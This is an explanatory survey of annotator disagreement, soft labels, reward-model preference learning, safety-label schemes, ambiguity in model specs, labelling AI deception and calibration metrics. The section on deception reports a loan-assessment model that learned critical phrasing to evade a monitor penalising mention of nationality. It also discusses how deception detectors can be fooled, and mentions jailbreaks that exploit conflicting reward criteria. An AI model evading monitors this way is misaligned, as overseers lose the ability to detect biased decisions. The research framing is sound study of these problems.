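Annotators can label the same item differently depending on which question they answer, even when the questions seem equivalent. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four simple rules, each prohibiting anything with at least one of three features. They collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule and recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada to judge them.

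One group was asked only about the features. For a photograph of a dog, they said whether the dog was large, was poorly groomed or looked aggressive, and any yes counted as a violation of the rule. A second group read the rule, said whether the dog broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group judged every item. Since the rule depends only on the features, the two procedures should give the same result.

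| Rule | Prohibited features | Extra violations when people judged only features |
|---|---|---|
| School or office dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on clothing; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in apartments | Large; poorly groomed; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
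| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For all four rules, a higher percentage of people gave answers that implied a violation when they judged only the features. The difference was statistically significant for 38% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. Significant differences were most common where the features themselves were debatable. They appeared in 63% of the meals on which at least 20% of the first group disagreed with the rest.

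Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the difference. It did not come only from counting a single "yes" as a violation, because the second group also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. Nor did a lack of context explain it. "High skin exposure" means something different at an office and at a party, but a third group that knew the setting and not the rule still gave significantly different answers from people who judged the rule. It also made no significant difference whether people judged the rule before or after the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

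The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could hurt someone. Wrongly deciding that someone broke the dress code could get them into trouble, unlike wrongly describing their skirt as short. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. The researchers also selected items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller for a random sample of clothes or meals.

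Balagopalan and colleagues found that the difference carried over to models when they trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgements of the rule. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and predicted more violations where people saw none. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20% to 40% of the training labels were made noisy, or when 50% to 95% of the data was removed. For comments, switching to labels from people who had judged the rule improved accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with only 2.1 for switching to a larger model. More feature labels would not solve the problem, because they would reflect the same stricter standard.

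This comparison assumes that the direct judgements are right. One could argue instead that people who judge a rule are too lenient, and that the rule should apply whenever its conditions hold. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first or reach a judgement and then justify it, but they note that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. A designer who wants a system to reproduce people's decisions about a rule should therefore collect those decisions rather than assume that feature labels can replace them.

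### Personal opinions and prescribed answers

Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish two purposes of labelling. In descriptive annotation, the designer wants to know what different people believe and keeps the variation in their labels. In prescriptive annotation, the designer writes detailed guidelines and wants everyone to apply them in the same way. Balagopalan and colleagues, who discuss this work, use "descriptive" more broadly, for any question about whether a feature is present, so their term covers both of Röttger's approaches.

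| Approach | Question about a comment | Likely meaning of a split vote |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive (Röttger) | Do you consider this comment hateful? | People have different standards |
| Prescriptive (Röttger) | Does this comment fit our written definition of hateful speech? | Someone misapplied the definition, or it has a gap |
| Normative (Balagopalan) | Does this comment break our rule against hateful speech? | People differ over the facts or over how strictly to apply the rule |

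One good reason to prescribe a single answer is that some questions have one regardless of what people think. A handwritten digit is normally a 3 or an 8, for example, and Chew and colleagues consider a single shared truth reasonable for recognising digits and objects. In other cases, an institution needs a single answer. A school must either serve a meal or not, and pupils can fairly expect the same dress code to apply to all of them. Legal systems also have to decide disputed facts, and do so through procedures such as requiring a unanimous jury. A written definition also lets others check the labels against it and criticise the definition itself. Without one, it's hard to tell whether an unusual label is a mistake.

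However, prescribing an answer does not show that it is right. A rule that dogs over 25 kilograms are large would remove most disagreement about "large", but it would also replace the ordinary concept with a more precise one that somebody chose. A majority vote can hide this choice. If annotators receive no definition and the designer keeps only the most popular answer, the labels look as if everyone applied one standard, even when annotators applied several. Later sections discuss this problem for labels such as "harmful" and "better".

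### What a majority vote discards

Suppose 51 people label a blurred photograph, 30 as "cat" and 21 as "dog". The majority label is "cat", just as it would be if all 51 had chosen it. A soft label keeps the proportions, with 59% for "cat" and 41% for "dog".

As in the earlier example of laptops and notebooks, a model minimises its loss by matching the proportions in its labels. The best prediction is therefore 59% "cat" and 41% "dog" with the soft label, but 100% "cat" with the majority label.

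Taking the majority label discards the 41% of votes for "dog" before training begins. This is useful if those votes are slips, but harmful if they show that the picture really is unclear. Even a label from one randomly chosen annotator would distort the target less, because such labels preserve the proportions on average. A soft label also gives the proportions for each photograph, so the model does not have to estimate them from similar ones.

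Peterson and colleagues tested the effect by training eight network designs on CIFAR-10H, using either its soft labels or the usual single labels for the same images. They scored both versions against single labels, so the scoring did not favour the soft ones. One test used other CIFAR-10 images, and another, ImageNet-Far, used shrunken ImageNet photographs of things only loosely related to the training classes, such as a zebra whose correct label was "horse".

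| Test images | Accuracy with single labels | Accuracy with soft labels | Loss with single labels | Loss with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy improved only slightly, but loss fell by 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet-Far. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only a little less confident when right. Their second-ranked classes matched people's second choices about 5% more often.

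These gains occurred even though each photograph has a correct answer. A person who labels a tiny, blurred cat as a dog is wrong about the animal, but the label shows that the pixels also fit a dog, and the pixels are the model's only input. Soft labels can therefore be useful without implying that every answer is equally correct.

Collecting many judgements per image is expensive. Peterson and colleagues compared networks trained on the same number of images but different numbers of judgements. Their half a million judgements could instead have labelled half a million different images once each, and the experiment doesn't show which would have been the better use of the money.

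Experts' votes can help in the same way. In *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification*, Koller, Kauermann and Zhu (2022) used satellite images that ten remote-sensing experts had sorted into 17 types of urban and natural area. The experts often disagreed, especially about the urban types. A network trained on their vote shares for the urban types performed better on unseen areas than one trained on the majority label, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

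A soft label does not record why people disagreed. A 70:30 split could mean that everyone was unsure, that 30% of annotators had a different standard, or that 30% misread the instructions. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know who gave which answer, and preferably to ask the same people again, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did.

### Can language models predict disagreement?

Collecting a hundred human votes per example is too expensive for most datasets, so researchers have tested whether models can predict the votes. In 2020, Nie and colleagues found that models trained on single labels did this poorly. On the SNLI pairs, the closest model's predictions were at a distance of 0.22 from the human votes, compared with 0.06 between the two groups of people. The models matched the majority label about 90% of the time on the examples where people agreed most, but about half the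 time on those where people agreed least. The most accurate models were not consistently the best at predicting how the votes would divide.

The majority label is also a poor standard for judging such predictions. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model that predicted ChaosNLI's votes perfectly would seem badly underconfident by that standard.

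Newer language models can estimate what percentage of annotators would choose a label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary chat models, which they tested both with and without a request to reason step by step. Reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought by practising on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics. The researchers also trained ModernBERT, a much smaller model, on thousands of examples with human vote shares.

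The table covers examples on which between a third and a half of annotators disagreed with the majority. It shows how many percentage points each prediction was from the human share, so lower is better. The first three columns are averages across the five model sizes.

| Judgement | Chat model, no reasoning | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model | ModernBERT, trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
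| Which chatbot answer is more helpful | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 | 9.4 |
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 | 24.6 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 | 14.8 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 15.3 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 | 13.8 |

On all five judgements, the reasoning models did worse than the chat models that reasoned step by step. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. Since step-by-step reasoning improved the chat models' predictions, reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one correct answer makes models worse at predicting several answers. They read 40 examples on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning was based on everyone applying the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's answer reflected people's different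 backgrounds.

None of the language models' averages in the table is good. Because the minority share was always between a third and a half, answering "50%" every time would be off by at most 16.7 points, less than every average in the first three columns. The comparison is a little unfair because the models were not told that every example was divisive. ModernBERT's best result, an error of 9.4 points, may come mostly from predicting a nearly even split every time. On a random sample of chatbot answers, its predictions of where people would disagree had almost no correlation with where they did (0.003).

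Training on human votes was more clearly useful for hate speech. On a random sample of posts, the predictions of DeBERTa, another small model trained on vote shares, correlated at 0.55 with the actual level of disagreement. The best language model reached 0.46 without that training. Larger language models predicted the majority label better, but size helped less in predicting disagreement, and the larger models were sometimes worse on the most divisive examples.

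## What happens when the disputed label is "better" or "harmful"?

Developers also train chat models on labels such as "better" and "harmful", which people apply by different standards. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the chat model so that it gives answers that the reward model scores highly.

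### How a reward model learns "better"

The reward model reads a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, the reward. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the rewards of two answers, A and B, into the probability that an annotator prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a 50% predicted chance that an annotator prefers A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as image classification, with the annotator's choice as the label. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest when A leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But developers often keep only the majority label. Every such pair then counts as a win for A, so the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows.

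How much this matters depends on how often annotators disagree, and why. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured disagreement in two datasets that kept each annotator's judgments. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four annotators per pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

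The researchers sorted samples of these divisive pairs by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
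| How much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Whether safety calls for a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and neither length is wrong. Only the last row mainly concerns mistakes, which were in the answers and which some annotators missed or considered minor. The researchers did not always agree on the cause. When three of them independently labelled the same pairs, their agreement was just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

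### Reward models on divisive pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained reward models and tested them on 500 pairs of answers from each dataset. One type of model predicted the 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2 directly. The table shows the average gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair after training on combined votes.

| Test pairs | Gap between the two predicted scores |
|---|---|
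| Annotators agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Annotators strongly preferred different answers | 1.34 |
| All divisive pairs | 1.22 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |

The gap is measured in favor of whichever answer the model prefers, so any error widens it, and even ties have a gap above zero. The gap for divisive pairs was much closer to the gap for pairs with a clear winner than to the gap for ties. It was wider still where annotators had strong and opposite preferences. A chat model trained on such rewards is rewarded nearly as much for adopting one side's taste as for avoiding an answer that everyone dislikes.

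Training Bradley–Terry models on every vote instead of the majority label made them less confident, even on pairs where annotators agreed. On those pairs in MultiPref, the average probability of the model's preferred answer fell from 79% to 67%. The researchers report that these models still failed to separate divisive pairs from the rest, although training on every vote should help because it makes 50% the best prediction for an evenly split pair. Equal rewards from even a perfect model of this type would be ambiguous, since they could mean that everyone finds the answers equally good or that half the annotators love each one.

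The proposed alternative predicts a range of rewards for each answer, which can be wide when opinions differ. It scored 0.16 higher at distinguishing pairs of answers that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed about, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Why the most popular answer may not be the most beneficial

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators judge by different criteria that are not in the reward model's input, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. These criteria, which the paper calls hidden context, can be the annotator's income, mood or values, or the question the developers asked.

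Let p(a,b) be the share of annotators who prefer answer a to answer b, with p(a,a) set to ½. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a,b) over all the answers b. To see why it appears, suppose that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives, for each answer a,

Σ_b 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)) = Σ_b p(a,b)

The left side is the number of comparisons the reward model expects a to win, and the right side is the number it does win, in proportion. The left side rises with r_a in the same way for every answer, so an answer that wins more comparisons must have a higher reward. (The full theorem adds a small penalty on large rewards, which does not change the order.)

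Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and three answers have the following benefits on a common scale.

| Answer | Benefit, high income (80%) | Benefit, low income (20%) | Average benefit | Borda count |
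|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.30 |
| Gives advice on essays | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| Suggests campus visits | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.43 |

The grant answer has the highest average benefit but the lowest Borda count. It wins only 20% of its comparisons with each of the other two answers, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.30. The votes record which answer each student preferred, but not that the grant was worth 20 to some of them. More votes from the same population would not change the ranking.

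Borda count can also go against the majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of such voting problems in machine learning, notes that it can fail to choose an option that beats every other head-to-head. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but its Borda count is 0.57 and B's is 0.63, because everyone prefers B to C. Without C, A would win. The other answers that developers include in the training data can therefore affect which of two answers has the higher reward.

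The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any reward. Real reward models meet neither condition, so the theorem describes what they tend towards, not exactly what they learn. If annotators scored each answer instead of comparing two, a model trained to minimise squared error would approach the average benefit, but only if one person's 4 meant the same as another's.

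Hidden context can also come from the developers. One widely used dataset from Anthropic combines comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both gets no information about which criterion an annotator used. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that when a model predicts a range of rewards, its predictions become uncertain where the two criteria conflict. Some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training, exploit this conflict. Penalising answers with uncertain rewards made the reward model much less likely to favour jailbroken answers.

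### Where harm taxonomies draw their lines

Developers need harm labels to train both chat models and guard models, which are classifiers that check prompts and answers for unsafe content. They have no common set of labels. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least ten mismatched schemes, and calls its own translation between them "a documented judgment, not a measurement". Several laboratories refer to a taxonomy from the MLCommons Safety Working Group, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), but many organisations keep their own definitions.

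The next table compares three schemes. *DANGERLENS* (2026) uses its categories to report how models handle dangerous requests. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) merges nine safety datasets into one, called GuardZoo. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) covers images as well as text.

| Scheme | Harm categories | Some of its choices |
|---|---|---|
| *DANGERLENS* | 8 | Separates self-harm from injury to others, and misuse of personal data from hacking |
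| GuardZoo | 15 | Puts hate speech and discrimination together, and includes AI agents that break their operating policies |
| *SafeAtlas-VL* | 15, with 55 subcategories | Uses five ordered levels instead of only "safe" and "unsafe" |

Mo and colleagues merged hate speech with discrimination because the two often occurred together. This removes a boundary that annotators would have disagreed about, but categories that often occur together can still be different. Sea anemones and anemone fish, for example, often appear in the same photo, but ImageNet labels them as separate classes.

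The schemes also differ on whether one text can belong to several categories. *PL-Guard* (2025), which presents a Polish safety dataset, first labelled its texts with Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. Llama Guard gave 99% of them a single category, so annotators were told to choose only one. In GuardZoo, where annotators could choose several, 35% of the unsafe examples have more than one. The two datasets contain different texts, but the 99% figure may result more from how Llama Guard assigns categories than from the texts themselves.

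A guard model trained on one labeling scheme does badly on another. Mo and colleagues tested a version of Llama Guard 3 on GuardZoo. It separated safe from unsafe examples with 70% accuracy, but scored only 14 out of 100 for naming the right categories, on a measure that penalizes both missed categories and false alarms. After further training on GuardZoo's labels, its accuracy rose to 88% and its category score to 70. Much of the low first score must come from the mismatch between the two label sets, since a model cannot give a category it wasn't trained to use. But the retrained model's category score was only 46 on two source datasets left out of the training.

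### How consistent are safety labels?

To relabel GuardZoo's 32,460 examples, Mo and colleagues asked three models from different companies whether each was unsafe and, if so, in which categories. The models gave identical answers for 20,133 examples, and people decided the labels for the other 12,327 (38%). That share includes texts that all three models called unsafe but put in different categories, so it overstates disagreement about safety itself. Nobody reviewed the unanimous answers, so mistakes that all three models share remain, as in ReaL.

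*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looked for wrong labels in 11 sets of comments and conversations. Its algorithm assumes that similar texts should have the same label, so it flags labels that differ from those of similar texts. It flagged 6.2% of labels on average, ranging from 2.2% for obscene comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's harmlessness conversations. People did not check all of the flagged labels.

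Some of the flagged labels are plainly wrong, such as "harmless" for a conversation in which a chatbot explains how to drug someone in a bar. Whether others are wrong depends on what the label describes. One exchange labelled "unsafe" consists of a question about hacking Amazon to get free books and a reply that this can't be done legally. The label is wrong for the reply but arguably right for the question. The algorithm is also likely to miss systematic errors, because when annotators mislabel a whole group of similar comments, each comment's label matches those of its neighbours.

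Graders can differ even more when they judge whether a chatbot gave in to a harmful request. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) gave the same 900 replies to eight language models. Llama-3.1-8B counted none as compliance, while Claude Opus 5 counted 179, or 19.9%. Rerunning three of the smaller graders changed their counts by at most three replies, so chance does not explain the spread. The graders evidently drew the boundary of "compliance" differently, and a laboratory could report a very safe or a fairly unsafe chatbot depending on which grader it used.

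### Can written rules settle the meaning?

Some developers publish long documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Developers use these documents in training, often by having a model judge answers against them, so the documents become part of the labelling procedure. If the rules were clear enough, careful readers would give the same answer the same label.

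In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this with requests that force a choice between two good values. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request for each pair. They also wrote versions in which the user strongly favors one of the two values. In one example, the user wants a punchy paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats.

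Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and scored the answers on it. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of about 300,000 requests, and most of the models differed on more than 70,000. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these figures don't measure how often models differ in everyday use. The models could also differ simply because their companies have different rules.

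A comparison of five OpenAI models avoids that problem, because OpenAI intends them all to follow the Model Spec. Three graders, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the whole document and judged whether each answer complied. By the graders' majority vote, all five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests that the five had answered very differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues take these failures as a sign that the rules conflict, because a wide range of answers should be more likely to include an acceptable one if it exists. Another possible explanation is that these requests are harder for all five models.

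The graders' disagreement is more direct evidence of ambiguity, because they judged the same answers against the same text. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%.

| Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

Graders who found fault at random at these rates would agree about half the time. Corrected for chance, agreement among all three was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. In one dispute, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 judged that the answer complied because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. Their disagreement was about whether an omission can be inaccurate,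 since both agreed on what the answer contained.

### Contradictions and vague rules

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) objects that differences in behaviour are indirect evidence. Models may differ because of their training or abilities, and a contradiction stays hidden if they all resolve it in the same way. The researchers therefore examined the text of the Model Spec itself. They split it into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had a language model search each group for a situation in which two rules apply and no answer can satisfy both. The researchers confirmed five of the 13 contradictions it proposed.

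For example, two rules can conflict when a model edits code. The model should not change parts of a text that the user did not ask it to change, and code should normally run. If a user asks the model only to add comments to code that contains a syntax error, and wants nothing but code back, the model has to break one of these rules.

Five confirmed contradictions among 405 rules is not many, although the search may have missed some. The home-school dispute would not count as one, because it is about the meaning of a single rule. Vague rules seem to be the larger problem. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and had five models judge whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.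 That share was more than 85% for the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to ordinary answers such as a soup recipe.

A rule's wording is a poor guide to how much readers will disagree about what it permits. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose measuring ambiguity by asking people whether a rule permits particular cases. If a share x of their verdicts on a case are "yes", the case's score is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.36 for a 90:10 split and 1 for an even one. The rule's score is the average over the cases. With a language model playing the readers, this method distinguished rules written to sound clearer than they were from rules written to sound vaguer than they were. Asking a language model to rate the wording directly did not. The score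 depends on the choice of cases and readers, so it can be used to compare rules but not to establish that a rule is clear.

### Does better wording help?

He and colleagues also had a model rewrite five of the most disputed rules, and disagreement fell almost to zero on new conversations. The readers were a single model following 12 styles of legal interpretation, so human readers might still disagree. One rule originally said that an answer must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the new version says that it must not "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new version but arguably not the original. The rewrite made the rule easier to apply partly by requiring less, although most people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

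Agreement can rise while accuracy suffers. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked language models which requirements in regulatory texts an automated checker could verify. Adding boundary rules and worked examples to the instructions made the models unanimous on 71 requirements they had previously disputed, but their answers were right for only 57.7% of them. They were right on 88.8% of the requirements they had agreed on without this help. The disputed items were probably harder, but always answering "yes" would have scored 74.6% on them. A different set of equally correct examples raised the models' score to 75.9%, so the result depended on the choice of examples.

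A list of principles also leaves open how to weigh them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) used language models to infer written principles from people's choices between chatbot answers, then used the principles to predict new choices. Either a language model read the whole list and chose an answer, or each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Rewriting the principles raised agreement to 78%.

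OpenAI has handled this problem by adding instructions for individual cases. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a test of 596 prompts in which the grader sees the Model Spec and a short note on what compliance means for that prompt. They write that the Model Spec should be enough in theory, but the notes made grading more accurate. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, then was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) found that violations of Anthropic's constitution under adversarial questioning fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Models are clearly getting better at following the rules as their graders read them, but these scores can't show whether another careful reader would have read the rules the same way.

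### When does an answer count as deceptive?

"Deceptive" is harder to label than "harmful", because the label depends on what a model believes and intends as well as on what it writes. To test a tool that detects when an AI system deliberately misleads people, researchers need examples that are certainly deceptive and others that are certainly honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples do not yet exist. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome.

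Misleading behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be modelling its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One could test this by seeing what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. The same doubt applies to a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise applications from disfavoured groups in more critical language. This evaded the monitor, but the model could have planned to conceal its reasons or just acquired a habit of phrasing.

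Role-play causes a second difficulty. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture and assuring the President that everything was secure. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

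A prompt may also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish that a model knows a fact in one conversation and call it deceptive if it says the opposite in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was being honest when it falsely said it was Qwen.

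These difficulties remain even if labellers ignore intentions and label only known falsehoods, because they still have to establish what the model believes. Another option is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. But labellers would then mark any deception that the model does not write down as "honest". This error is systematic, so a detector that had learned only to recognise written plans to deceive would get a perfect score on these labels.

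## What does calibration measure when there is no single correct class?

When annotators disagree about an example, no single answer can match them all, so a classifier's probabilities matter as well as its top answer. Researchers usually judge these probabilities by calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A prediction usually counts as right if it matches the majority label. By that standard, a model can look badly calibrated even when its probabilities exactly match the share of annotators who chose each label.

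### Expected calibration error

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a model perfectly calibrated if, for every p, a share p of the predictions it makes with confidence p is correct. For example, of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be right.

Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

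ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example with nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
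| 40–60% | 2 | 54.5% | 50.0% | 4.5 |
| 60–80% | 4 | 68.8% | 75.0% | 6.3 |
| 80–100% | 3 | 86.7% | 66.7% | 20.0 |

The weighted average is about 10.4 points, or an ECE of 0.104. With ten narrower bins, the same predictions would give a different result.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. If seven out of ten pictures show cats, a model that always predicts "cat" with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. ECE also doesn't measure how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

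### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, and this confidence carries over to new examples that it gets wrong.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature T, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples kept out of training. The table applies three temperatures to the scores from the earlier example, which were 3 for "laptop", 2 for "notebook" and 0 for "desk".

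| Temperature | Laptop | Notebook | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 (no change) | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| 2 | 55% | 33% | 12% |

Temperature scaling does not affect accuracy because it keeps the classes in the same order, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. It also applies one temperature to every example, so it cannot lower a model's confidence on ambiguous pictures while raising it on clear ones.

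### A perfect copy of the annotators

Suppose annotators split 70:30 on every example, and a model gives exactly those probabilities. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy against that label is 100%. Its confidence is only 70%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. Raising its confidence to 100% would reduce the ECE to zero, but its probabilities would then no longer match the annotators' split on any example.

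The result reverses if the correct label is that of one annotator picked at random.

| Model's probabilities | ECE against majority labels | ECE against a random annotator's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 100:0 | 0 | 0.30 |

A model that exactly reproduces the distribution of annotators' votes always predicts the majority label, so its accuracy against that label is 100%. Its confidence in each prediction is the share of annotators who chose that label. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore one minus the average of that share, and it rises as annotators disagree more.

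Baan and colleagues showed this in 2022 on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per sentence pair. They compared a predictor that matched the votes exactly with RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on SNLI's single labels.

| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Average distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
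| Perfect copy of the votes | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The perfect copy had the worst ECE of the three. Its ECE of 0.25 also means that the majority label received 75% of the votes on average. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, on the test examples, so 0.03 is close to the best ECE that temperature scaling could achieve here.

### Distance from the annotators' votes

The last column of the table is the alternative that Baan and colleagues propose. For each example, they compare the model's probability for each class, fₖ, with the share of annotators who chose it, πₖ:

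distance = ½ Σₖ |fₖ − πₖ|

The distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' votes is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes for the two to match. If the votes are split 70:30 and the model gives 90:10, the distance is 0.2. Two other measures compare how evenly the model's probabilities and the annotators' votes are spread across the classes, and whether both rank the classes in the same order. RoBERTa ranked all three classes in the same order as the annotators on only 62% of the pairs, with or without temperature scaling.

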